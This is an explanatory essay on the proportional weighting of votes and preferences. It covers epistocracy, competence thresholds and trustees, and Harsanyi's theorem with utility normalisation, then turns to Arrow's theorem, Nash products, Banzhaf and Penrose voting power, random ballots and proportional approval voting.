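A public-spirited engineer would be a better guide, but she can know how fast the buses run without knowing how many extra minutes of travel a stop at the clinic is worth to somebody else, and her expertise gives her no authority to decide that for them. For this reason, Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who want power to be proportional to people's stakes, refuse to extend their principle to knowledge. They allow that giving the better informed extra weight may be acceptable when everyone's interests coincide. Otherwise, they want experts to influence decisions by persuading people.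 If the engineer explains that one of the roads floods and two neighbours change their minds, they are still casting their own votes.

Mill would answer that national affairs are everyone's joint concern. They are, but people can share a concern without sharing a goal, as Ada and Ben do with their 12,000. His limit on extra votes offers only partial protection. If 30 educated people have two votes each and 70 others have one, the educated can't win alone, but with just six allies they would be 36 people who could outvote the other 64.

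### Who decides who is wise?

In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, that some citizens are better at finding them, and, for the sake of argument, that those citizens would act in good faith. He objects to epistocracy because political power needs a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who objects to a system because it doesn't make him king is unreasonable, but someone can reasonably deny that the pope is an authority on politics, even if the pope is one.

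Education is the hardest case for Estlund, because he thinks nobody can reasonably deny that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely. But he denies that this justifies extra votes for educated people when only some of the population is educated, because they may also have more of some fault that cancels out the benefit. If racists were more likely to seek an education, for example, extra votes for graduates could make decisions worse. Estlund thinks this argument, known as the demographic objection, was also a good reason to reject the literacy tests that once kept poor Black citizens in the American South from voting.

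A defender of Mill could propose giving the extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matches the population by race, class and sex. Estlund replies that people could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody can measure or has thought of. For example, he suggests that the highly educated may be more sexually frustrated and would govern like puritans.

A merely possible bias probably shouldn't be enough to block a policy. If it is, a reasonable person could also object to equal votes, because the less educated may have hidden biases too. Estlund doesn't claim to have defended equal voting, and he isn't sure he would reject the extra weight that voters in small American states have in electing a president. He also admits that children are a problem for his view, because people usually justify denying them the vote by the kind of comparison he rules out.

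Brennan accepts that power must be justifiable to all reasonable people, and that his exam would probably not meet that standard. He imagines Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but sensibly votes as her well-informed sister advises. She may be a competent voter, but she would fail the exam. Brennan answers that letting incompetent people rule is also unjust, and that restricting the vote is the lesser injustice. This answer works only if the people who pass the exam are better voters.

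### Why people who pass might not vote better

Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that nobody has shown this. They compare political knowledge with statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. Similarly, knowledge can improve everyone's judgment while the people who have it are still worse voters on average.

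Suppose the people who pass the exam would be right 50 per cent of the time without their knowledge and 60 per cent with it, while those who fail are right 65 per cent of the time. The exam would then remove the better voters. Something like this could happen if the people who learn most about politics are partisans who study the candidates to win arguments and ignore whatever doesn't suit them.

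The objection still allows some use of experts. Ingham and Wiens think engineers should choose between designs for a bridge, because engineers' other differences from the public mostly don't affect which design they prefer. In politics, such differences often affect how people vote. They conclude only that there is no reason to expect an exam to lead to better decisions, and they say their objection doesn't favour universal suffrage either.

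Brennan, who defends epistocracy, replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that fairness doesn't require equal votes for everyone, and that the prediction of harm to disadvantaged groups relies on doubtful empirical assumptions. He has also argued that people mostly don't vote selfishly, but the partisans in the previous example need only be biased.

Brennan also proposes a "simulated oracle". Officials would survey people's preferences, backgrounds and political knowledge, then estimate how the same population would vote if everyone got full marks on a knowledge test. Ingham and Wiens object that this corrects only for differences the survey records, such as race and income, not for unrecorded ones, such as a taste for political conflict.

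The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra has a more promising idea. A lottery picks a random group of citizens, who study the issues and then vote. If everyone in the group takes part, they differ from the public only in knowing more. Brennan's version then adds an exam, which brings back the original problem. Without the exam, the lottery avoids both objections, but it no longer gives anyone power for being wiser than others.

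Landa and Pevnick (2019) think ordinary representative democracy can achieve something similar. Elected representatives have more reason than voters to study a question, because each representative's vote is more likely to affect the result and they can lose their seats. Both schemes first give people power and then a reason to learn, so nobody has to rank citizens by wisdom.

### Thresholds and trustees

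Some test of competence is unavoidable, since two-year-olds can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a minimum level of competence, above which everyone is treated as equally competent. They would use only tests that the public can accept as fair. Age is such a test for children. It's imprecise but doesn't insult anyone, and they think giving a child a right too early is riskier than giving it too late.

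Munn argues that people misapply competence tests when they use them to exclude the young. A well-informed 16-year-old may know far more than a 50-year-old who has never read a manifesto. She can vote in the next ordinary election after she turns 18, but a referendum on leaving a union of states may never be held again.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think most prisoners should keep their votes, because they will live under the resulting laws after their release. They also suspect that modern societies are too quick to exclude people with cognitive disabilities. People who can't judge their own interests at all would still lose their votes, but their interests would keep their full weight. The person most likely to represent those interests correctly would act as a trustee and vote on their behalf.

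A partly competent person would split her votes with a trustee. If her stakes entitle her to S votes and her competence is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, she casts cS votes and the trustee casts (1 − c)S. A woman with moderate dementia might cast half a vote while her brother casts the other half. But someone would have to publicly grade her competence at one half, the sort of humiliation the threshold was supposed to prevent. The best trustee may also have interests of his own, as the brother would if he stood to inherit her house.

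Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give parents no extra votes. They think parents know what their children need now but have no special insight into the children's long-term political interests, so the whole electorate should represent children on the main political questions. They think the case for this is even stronger for future generations.

Suppose a town of 6,000 adults has to dispose of toxic waste. A cheap shaft will probably leak in 200 years, while a safe one would cost every household money now. Four thousand adults want the cheap shaft and 2,000 want the safe one. If 50,000 future residents each have as much at stake as an adult living there today, they should have 50,000 votes between them.

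If the town spreads those votes equally over the electorate, every adult has about 9.3 votes instead of one, and the cheap shaft still wins by two to one. Future people gain nothing unless some adults change their minds for their sake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that adults would do so, and warn that designing institutions on the assumption that voters don't care about future generations would be insulting and might make the assumption true. They may be right, but spreading the votes equally gives future residents no protection from voters who don't care.

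The town could instead appoint one trustee for the future residents. With all 50,000 votes, the trustee would win every decision that affected those residents as much as this one, and the living would hardly govern themselves. A smaller share would avoid this, but whoever set it would in effect be choosing the shaft, because the trustee would need more than 2,000 votes to secure the safe shaft over the cheap one.

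## Weights in a sum of preferences

A vote records which option a person favours but not how strongly. Some methods of collective choice also use the strength of each preference. Each person gives every option a number, the method multiplies those numbers by the person's weight, and the option with the highest total wins. The best-known argument for this approach is a theorem from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which leads to a weighted sum but does not determine the weights.

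### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi gets the numbers from people's choices between gambles. Suppose Ada's best possible outcome is a three-month holiday, which scores 1, and her worst is no holiday, which scores 0. If she is indifferent between a one-month holiday for certain and a 70 per cent chance of a three-month holiday and otherwise none, one month scores 0.7. Economists call such scores von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

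The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles meet those conditions.
2. The preferences of the planner who decides for the group meet them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. If nobody thinks the first is worse and somebody thinks it is better, the planner prefers it.

It follows that the planner ranks options by

a × Ada's utility + b × Ben's utility

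where a and b are positive, with another term for each further person.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves this with very little mathematics, and the proof applies to the holiday example. Suppose the planner assigns a value of 1 to three months' holiday for each person and 0 to no holiday for either. Let *a* be the value of three months for Ada and none for Ben, and *b* the value of the reverse. One month is worth 0.7 to Ada and, say, 0.5 to Ben.

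A month for Ada alone is as good for her as a 70 per cent chance of three months, and Ben gets nothing either way. By the third premise, the planner is indifferent between the two, so a month for Ada alone is worth 0.7a. By the same reasoning, a month for Ben alone is worth 0.5b.

Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them a month and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives only Ada a month and tails gives only Ben a month. Each person has a 50 per cent chance of a month either way, so both are indifferent and the planner must be too. If a month for both is worth V, then

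½V = ½(0.7a) + ½(0.5b)

and V = 0.7a + 0.5b. The same steps work for any other holidays.

This proof assumes that Ada's and Ben's outcomes can occur in any combination. Harsanyi's own proof relied on that assumption without stating it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports that the original proof contains a mistake, but later economists have proved the theorem in several other ways.

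The premises are more controversial than the mathematics. The first coin toss always leaves Ada and Ben with equal holidays and the second never does, so people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third premise, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. If Ada and Ben have equal weights and would gain equally from a donor heart, Harsanyi's planner thinks tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ada, whereas Broome thinks the toss is fairer. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) adds that the theorem fails if people's preferences rest on their own subjective probabilities.

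### Doubling the scale and halving the weight

Someone who accepts all three premises still has to choose a and b. Three months for both is worth 1, so the weights must add up to 1, but 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy the premises as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do.

A weight also means nothing until the planner has fixed the utility scales. Suppose Ada's weight is 0.6. If her utilities ran from 0 to 2, one month would score 1.4 instead of 0.7. Halving her weight to 0.3 would cancel the change, because 0.3 × 1.4 and 0.6 × 0.7 are both 0.42. Both scales describe her choices between gambles equally well, so the planner can't tell from those choices which scale is right. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a planner can even build the weights into the scales and write the result as a plain sum. Giving everyone a weight of 1 therefore doesn't determine how much each person counts unless the scales are also fixed.

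*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem. That version can't guarantee equal weights, which would require the scale of each person's utility to have a meaning of its own.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a premise of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. An outcome with Ada at level 5 and Ben at level 8 is then as good as the reverse, so the planner must use the same scale for both. But the premise makes sense only if there is a fact about when Ada is as well off as Ben, so the equal weights come from a comparison that the planner had to make first.

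Philosophers disagree about whether the original theorem already involves comparing people's utilities. Broome thinks it presupposes these comparisons. Richard Jeffrey thought a planner could derive them from a social ranking that people judge to be fair. Harsanyi took a middle position and held that a rational planner must act *as if* she compared people's utilities, even when she lacks the facts to do so. The proof seems to fit Harsanyi's view best. A planner who gives Ada three months and Ben none has put a value on that outcome, whether or not she believes anyone can compare Ada's enjoyment with Ben's.

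### Does utility measure well-being?

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark disputed Harsanyi's belief that he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Ada's score of 0.7 for one month may not mean that the month gives her 70 per cent of the benefit of three, because the score could simply reflect a dislike of gambling.

Suppose Ada and Ben each have a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. Each would then be indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100, since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. Their utilities add up to 10 whether both are at 25 or one is at 100 and the other at 0. Harsanyi's sum with equal weights therefore ranks these outcomes as equally good, although the second contains twice as much well-being. Sen concluded that the theorem yields "only linearity". Weymark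 added that even the linearity depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, because squaring everyone's utilities would leave their rankings unchanged.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was accepting utilitarianism and camouflaging it with different words. Greaves admits that this reply missed the point, but she thinks Harsanyi was right anyway. She tentatively argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another, just as a box "twice the size" of another might have twice the height or twice the volume. Harsanyi's scale gave the phrase a definite meaning, so in her view there was no earlier quantity for him to get wrong. The scale can also be fixed without gambles. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. This method assumes that a life's well-being is the sum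 of the well-being in its years.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give a formal reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with an old-fashioned utilitarian who adds up well-being and ignores risk, and assume that her ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises. They prove that her well-being scores must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as well. Any planner who accepts the premises therefore maximises a weighted sum of well-being. The proof makes Harsanyi's position coherent, but Sen's supporters can reject the assumption that such an extension exists, since there is none in the square-root example.

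Weymark conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, though he didn't think it rescued Harsanyi's argument.

A second objection matters more for how much each person should count. Even if utility measures well-being for each person taken separately, the theorem still leads to a weighted sum with unknown weights. Greaves accepts this, and Fleurbaey and Mongin don't claim to have found the weights.

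### Two versions of equal weight

The usual way to set the weights is normalisation, which means putting people's scores on a common scale before adding them. Suppose Ada and Ben score four options as follows.

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One method equalises the range, the distance between a person's best and worst options. Another equalises the variance, the average squared distance of a person's scores from their own mean. A third, which Sen mentioned in 1970, sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes the scores add up to 1.

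| What the method equalises | w | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | y |
| Variance | 0 | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2 | x |
| Sum of scores | 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.5 | x |

Ada's and Ben's scores already have equal ranges. Their variances are about 0.18 and 0.25, so equalising the variances means dividing Ada's scores by 0.43 and Ben's by 0.5, the square roots of the variances. By the range method's standard, this gives Ada about 17 per cent more weight than Ben, and x beats y whenever her extra weight is above about 5 per cent. Each method therefore gives weights that are equal by its own standard but unequal by the other's.

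Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that equal variances come closest to giving everyone an equal say. Suppose Ben sorts the options into two piles, so any choice between the piles matters to him as much as a choice can, while Ada cares about one option and is nearly indifferent among the rest. Equal ranges give people like Ben more influence over most choices than people like Ada.

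Their main example uses moral theories, where the mathematics is the same. Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1 per cent credence to a theory that forbids all lies. If the two theories have equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie then mustn't lie, even to save her family from a murderer at the door. This is a strong argument against equal ranges, at least when one party has very few grades of preference.

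Sen offered the third method only to show that equal ranges weren't uniquely fair. Its flaw is that it rewards people who like few things. If Ada's preferences were reversed, so that she disliked only x, her favourite options would score 0.34 instead of 0.95. Equal variances would give her the same influence either way. But Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that equalising variances can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on every theory involved, than the opposite choices. If the parallel between theories and people holds, the method could leave everyone worse off.

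In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl scale people's preferences so that a little extra power would be worth the same to each person, where power is the loss a person can impose on everyone else. Suppose the median resident of a large town wants to spend 20 per head on parks, but a few enthusiasts raise the average ideal to 40. If everyone's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, a sum with identical scales leads to spending of 40, while the equal-power scale leads to 20. Immorlica and colleagues say that they are choosing a scale, since people's "true" utilities have no absolute size to discover.

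### More options, different weights

A planner also has to decide which options to normalise over. If she fixes the scales separately for each decision, the cycle among Ada, Ben and Clara's three plans returns, because with only two options, equal ranges turn every preference into a single vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every statistical method produces such cycles when used this way. They prefer to fix the scales once, across all the decisions a person might face, which also allows one decision to matter more to Ada than to Ben. This would be hard in practice, because the planner would need to know where four holidays rank among everything Ada could ever choose.

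Normalising within one decision also gives power to whoever writes the list of options. Suppose someone adds a fifth option that scores 0 for Ada and −1 for Ben. Ben's range is now 2, so equalising the ranges halves his scores, and the winner changes because x now beats y by 1 to 0.55, even though nobody wanted the new option. People can also gain by lying. With the original four options, Ada could report 0 for y and turn her defeat into a three-way tie. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences has both problems, unless one party dictates the result.

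### Comparing people anyway

All these methods compare people, though they look like ways to avoid doing so. Giving everyone an equal range means counting the gap between Ada's best and worst options as equal to the gap between Ben's. That would be absurd if she were choosing between treatments for severe pain and he were choosing a colour for the waiting room.

A defender might reply that the method was not meant to measure how people feel. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish the claim that people's ranges really are equal from the claim that it's fair to treat them as equal. Treating them as equal can make sense even if they aren't, for example to stop a "utility monster", a person with enormously strong preferences, from controlling every decision. But then treating the ranges as equal is a moral decision about how much people should count, and the planner needs to defend it as one.

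Another approach is to look for a common unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define people's utilities as comparable if the same transfer raises each person's score by the same amount. Money could be that unit if everyone's score rose by 1 for each extra pound, however much they already had. The arithmetic would then be consistent, but a pound would count the same for a millionaire as for someone who can't pay the rent. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between several available units requires further economic or moral considerations.

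The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit. This unit at least measures something about how people feel. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, by this measure, a more sensitive person would gain more from the same rise in income, so she would often have the stronger case for the money.

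*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) proposes a way to derive a unique set of weights from preferences over gambles alone. This removes the arbitrariness, but evidence of how much Ada suffers can then affect her weight only if it shows up in someone's choices between gambles.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

A planner could give up on scores and use only people's rankings, which is how most elections work. Kenneth Arrow, who thought comparisons of utility between people had no meaning, proved in 1951 that this has a cost. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) gives a standard version of his theorem. With at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking while meeting three conditions:

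- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

None of these conditions requires equal weights, so the theorem is not an argument for equal weights. Unequal weights don't avoid the theorem's result either. If Ada has four votes and Ben and Clara have three each, any two of them can still outvote the third, and their cycle remains. If Ada has seven votes, the cycle disappears, but only because she decides everything.

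Sen showed that the limits in Arrow's theorem change once a planner can compare people's utilities, so the theorem does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that no method can combine preferences fairly. Harsanyi's sum with fixed scales meets all three conditions because it uses information that rankings leave out. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses a common unit and otherwise accepts Arrow's axioms must add up utilities. But if she normalises utilities separately for each decision, she breaks the second condition, as the example of Ben's fifth option showed.

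### A weight is not a share

It's tempting to think that weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Ada 60 per cent of whatever she and Ben are dividing. Under a weighted sum, they may give her everything. Suppose the two divide one unit of a good, and each person's utility equals the amount they receive. If Ada gets s, the total is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

This sum keeps rising until s reaches 1, so Ben gets nothing. The result would be the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Someone who set those weights to reflect a small difference in need would not expect Ben to get nothing.

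The weighted Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains together and uses the weights as exponents. The planner maximises

s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.4

At the maximum, 0.6/s = 0.4/(1 − s), so Ada gets 0.6 and Ben gets 0.4. In this simple case, the rule gives the proportional division that Aristotle's formula requires when the weights are the relevant quality.

The sum can also divide the good if each extra bit matters less than the one before. With square-root utilities and the same weights, Ada gets about 0.69 and Ben 0.31. With logarithmic utilities, they get exactly 0.6 and 0.4, because the weighted sum is then the logarithm of the Nash product.

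Doubling Ada's scale multiplies every Nash product by the same number, so the ranking of the options stays the same, and nobody can secretly change a person's weight by changing their scale. This makes the rule attractive to planners who don't want to compare people. But Caradonna and Raines show that the Nash product, the sum with equal ranges and Harsanyi's sum are all plain sums in different common units. The Nash product's unit is a proportional gain, so the rule counts doubling Ada's gains as equal to doubling Ben's.

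The planner also has to choose the baseline for measuring gains. Suppose Ada would get 0.2 even without an agreement. With *equal* weights, maximizing the Nash product gives her that 0.2 plus half of the remaining 0.8, for a total of 0.6, the same share she got with the larger weight. Giving more to people with better fallbacks suits a theory of bargaining, but it's a doubtful basis for fairness, since they are often the people who need the money least.

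The Nash product also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose Ada and Ben have equal weights and toss a coin for the whole unit. Each expects 0.5, so the product of their expectations is 0.25, but the product is zero if either receives the unit. A planner who judges by expectations therefore ranks the toss above both of its possible results, which violates the second premise. If the planner judges only the results instead, the toss is worse than an equal split even though Ada and Ben are indifferent between them, which violates the third. People who agree with Broome about coin tosses may see the violation of the second premise as an advantage.

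### One person against nine

These rules differ most in how they treat small minorities who are badly off. Suppose nine people form a majority and Clara is the tenth. Four policies would lead to these levels of well-being, measured on a common scale with a meaningful zero.

| Policy | Each of the nine | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 1 |
| Q | 98 | 9 |
| R | 90 | 25 |
| S | 40 | 40 |

With equal weights, the plain sum, priority to the worse off, the Nash product and maximin each select a different policy. Priority here means adding up the square roots of people's well-being. Maximin selects the policy under which the worst-off person does best. The last column gives the smallest majority for which each rule would rank P above Q.

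| Rule | Selects | Majority needed for P to beat Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | P | 5 people |
| Priority | Q | 20 people |
| Nash product | R | 109 people |
| Maximin | S | No majority is large enough |

The sum leaves Clara at 1 because moving to Q would lower the nine's total by 18 and raise hers by only 8. Priority and the Nash product protect her against larger majorities than the sum does, but under both, a large enough majority still outweighs her, even if each member would lose only a little.

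Maximin always protects Clara, but the sacrifices it requires of the others are hard to accept. Moving from R to S takes 50 from each of the other nine people to give Clara 15. Rawls argued that people who didn't know which position they would occupy would choose by maximin. Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone, which leads back to maximizing the sum. Someone with a one in ten chance of being Clara has an expected well-being of 90.1 under P and 40 under S. Refusing P seems reasonable, given how bad Clara's life would be, but choosing S over R would require extraordinary caution.

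The Nash product gives people absolute protection against being left at zero. If P left Clara at exactly zero, its product would be zero, and any policy that kept everyone above zero would beat P. The choice of policy can therefore depend on where zero is set. Adding 100 to everyone's score under every policy would leave all gains and losses unchanged, but the Nash product would then select P instead of R.

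A planner who prefers a sum could protect Clara by giving her extra weight. If everyone else has a weight of 1, the sum selects Q once hers exceeds 2.25, R once it exceeds 4.5, and S once it exceeds 30. But under Harsanyi's theorem the same weights apply in every situation. If Clara had a weight of 5 and later became as well off as everyone else, the planner would still take 4 units from someone else to give her 1. Under the priority rule, her advantage would disappear as she caught up.

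## Voting weight, power and share of the outcomes

The priority rule and the Nash product protect Clara only if someone knows how well off each policy would leave her, and most votes don't collect that information. When people simply vote, proportionality could apply to the weight of a person's vote, to her power (how often that vote can change the outcome), or to her share of the outcomes. Setting proportional weights often doesn't make power or shares of the outcomes proportional.

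### Forty-nine votes worth no more than one

Suppose Ada has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Clara has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the coalitions in which she is critical, meaning that the coalition has enough votes to pass a proposal but would fail without her.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 99 | Ada, Ben |
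| Ada and Clara | 51 | Ada, Clara |
| Ada, Ben and Clara | 100 | Ada |

Ada is critical three times, and Ben and Clara once each. Dividing by the total of five gives power of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Ben's 49 votes give him no more power than Clara's one, because Ada needs only one of them to win and neither can win without her.

Moving a single vote can change these figures a lot. If Ada gives one of her votes to Clara, any two of the three can pass a proposal, so each has a third of the power. If she instead takes one from Ben, she has 51 and decides everything. Her power is 1/3 with 49 votes, 3/5 with 50 and 1 with 51. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) mentions the German coalition of 2021–25, whose three parties had won 26, 15 and 12 per cent of the vote. If the parties had used those figures as weights and settled their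 disagreements by majority, any two could have outvoted the third, so the largest would have had no more power than the smallest.

Power also differs from getting one's way. If Ada, Ben and Clara each favour or oppose every proposal at random, Ada gets her way 87.5 per cent of the time and the other two 62.5 per cent. Someone with no vote would still get their way half the time, by luck.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. This assumption is reasonable for people writing a constitution, who can't know who will side with whom, but it is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. If Ada and Clara never agree, Clara's vote will never help to pass a proposal, whatever power the index assigns her.

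### Delegates of large and small countries

In 1946, when governments were designing a successor to the League of Nations, the geneticist Lionel Penrose asked how much power each country's delegate should have if citizens of all countries are to have equal power.

A citizen can change an international decision only if her vote decides how her country votes and her country's vote decides the outcome. Her power is the product of those two probabilities. Penrose assumed that there are two options and that each citizen is equally likely to favour either one, independently of everyone else. Her vote decides the national result only if the rest of the country splits evenly. With n voters, the probability of that is about

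√(2 / (πn))

If votes are independent and equally likely to go either way, a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million voters and 1 in 2,500 in a country of four million. Quadrupling the population only halves each citizen's chance, so the larger country's delegate needs twice as much power, not four times as much, to give citizens of both countries equal influence. In general, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the country's population.

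The rule specifies how much power each delegate should have, but not the voting weights that would produce it. Weights of 2 and 1 don't guarantee power in that ratio, as the example of 50, 49 and 1 shows, so when there are few delegates someone has to search for weights that do.

Many decisions have more than two options. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) models delegates who choose a point on a scale, such as a tax rate. Each delegate takes the position of the median voter at home, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. A citizen's chance of being her country's median voter is 1/n, so a citizen of the country of four million has a quarter of the chance that a citizen of the country of one million has. But the median of many independent opinions varies less than the median of a few, so the larger country's delegate is near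 the middle of the assembly about twice as often. A weight of 2 against 1 then makes him decisive four times as often, which offsets his citizens' smaller chance of being the median voter. Equal influence therefore again requires weights proportional to the square root of population, though for a different reason.

Both arguments assume that a person's opinions are no closer to her compatriots' than to foreigners'. The result changes if opinions within each country also shift together from issue to issue. Even when the spread of these national shifts is only 1 per cent of the spread among individuals, the formula in Kurz and colleagues' model puts the larger country's delegate in the middle only about 0.6 per cent more often than the smaller one's. He has almost no advantage left, so he needs almost four times the weight. Small national shifts are therefore enough to bring back weights roughly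 proportional to population. In yes-or-no votes, proportionality returns for a different reason, because the chance of an exact tie falls in proportion to the population, rather than its square root, when whole countries lean one way or the other.

*Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2012) cites work by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi that rejects the independence assumption on empirical grounds. Kurz and colleagues allow that the writers of a constitution may have moral reasons to ignore national differences, but they say that assuming independence needs special justification. They seem right about nations, whose citizens share laws, newspapers and industries. Governments have not always chosen between the rules on their merits. Under the European Union's Treaty of Nice, voting weights roughly followed the square root of population, so Germany, with 15.9 per cent of the people,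 had 8.2 per cent of the votes. When the member states negotiated a more proportional system, Poland's leaders appealed to Penrose, and Kurz and colleagues remark that politicians cite him when it suits their interests.

### Sixty against forty

Among 100 people with one vote each, a permanent bloc of 60 defeats the other 40 every time, so the minority's share of the outcomes is zero. The Banzhaf index still gives every voter the same power, because it ignores who agrees with whom.

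Electing a parliament in proportion to votes doesn't fix this. The minority gets 40 of 100 seats, but its representatives still lose every vote. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) makes this point about a faction of 49 per cent.

Koriyama and colleagues assume that a person cares about how often she gets her way, and that each further success matters less to her than the one before. Suppose there is one country of 5 million people and four of 1 million, where everyone in a country agrees and the countries' opinions are independent. If weights are proportional to population, the large country decides everything. Its citizens always get their way, while the others do so only when they happen to agree with it, which is half the time. If its weight drops from 5 to 3, it loses only when all four small countries oppose it, which happens in one of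 every 16 decisions on average. Its citizens then get their way 93.75 per cent of the time and the others 56.25 per cent.

If a person's satisfaction is the square root of her success rate, this change raises total satisfaction slightly, from 7.83 million to 7.84 million. If satisfaction equals the success rate, the total falls from 7 million to 6.94 million. The case for favouring small countries therefore depends on how quickly the value of an extra win falls as a person's success rate rises. People who always lose plausibly care more about their next win than people who always win, but nobody has measured how satisfaction varies with success rate.

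No set of weights can give the 40 two decisions in five, however. With two permanent blocs, the one with more weight wins every decision. Giving the smaller bloc that share requires a different way of turning votes into decisions.

### Drawing a ballot

The simplest method is to draw one ballot at random and choose the option marked on it. The 40 then have a 40 per cent chance of winning each decision. Each person decides the outcome one time in a hundred, however many others agree with her, and anyone with two ballots decides it twice as often. Nobody gains by lying about her preference, because her ballot has an effect only if it is drawn, and it then determines the outcome alone.

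These draws resemble Broome's weighted lotteries for goods, except that repeating them many times turns chances into something close to shares. Over only five decisions, the minority wins two on average but has an 8 per cent chance of winning none.

The more serious problem with a random ballot is that it passes over compromises. Suppose 60 of 100 voters favour one option and 40 favour another, and each values their favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.9. Drawing a ballot gives each member of the majority an expected 0.6 and each member of the minority 0.4, so everyone would be better off with the compromise. But even if the other 99 name the compromise on their ballots, each voter gains a little by naming their own favourite instead. One of the methods in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* uses conditional commitments,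 in which a person promises to approve a compromise if enough others do. Voters then no longer gain by holding out, because doing so can make the compromise fail.

Using chance only as a last resort can also discourage agreement. *Towards a New Democracy* discusses a council that tosses a coin between two options if it fails to reach consensus. A single dissenting member can then block any agreement and get a 50 per cent chance of her own option. Drawing a ballot is better in this respect, since her chance in a council of 20 would be only 5 per cent.

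### Five seats for sixty and forty

People filling several seats at once can divide them without a random draw. Under proportional approval voting, or PAV, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes. She adds 1 point to a committee's score for the first member she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The committee with the highest total wins.

Suppose there are five seats, and 60 voters approve all of one party's candidates while 40 approve all of another's. The table shows how many points each additional seat adds.

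| | First seat | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of the 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Party of the 40 | 40 | 20 | 13.3 | 10 |

The five largest numbers are 60, 40, 30, 20 and 20, so the larger party gets three seats and the smaller party gets two. If every approved winner counted for a full point, the larger party would take all five. The fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 are essentially the only ones that divide seats in proportion to support whenever voters split into separate parties like this.

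The division of the seats is fair, but the three majority members can still outvote the two minority members on every decision. PAV therefore gives the minority a share of the outcomes only when the items chosen are themselves what people want, as they might be if voters were choosing five films for a festival.

### Equal influence or equal benefit

PAV comes from a dispute in Sweden in the 1890s. The country was about to introduce universal suffrage, and conservatives, who expected to become a minority, wanted proportional representation. The mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed a rule in 1894, and Thorvald Thiele answered with PAV a year later. Under Phragmén's rule, every voter earns imaginary money at the same rate. As soon as a candidate's supporters can together afford the fixed price of a seat, they buy it for the candidate, and their balances return to zero.

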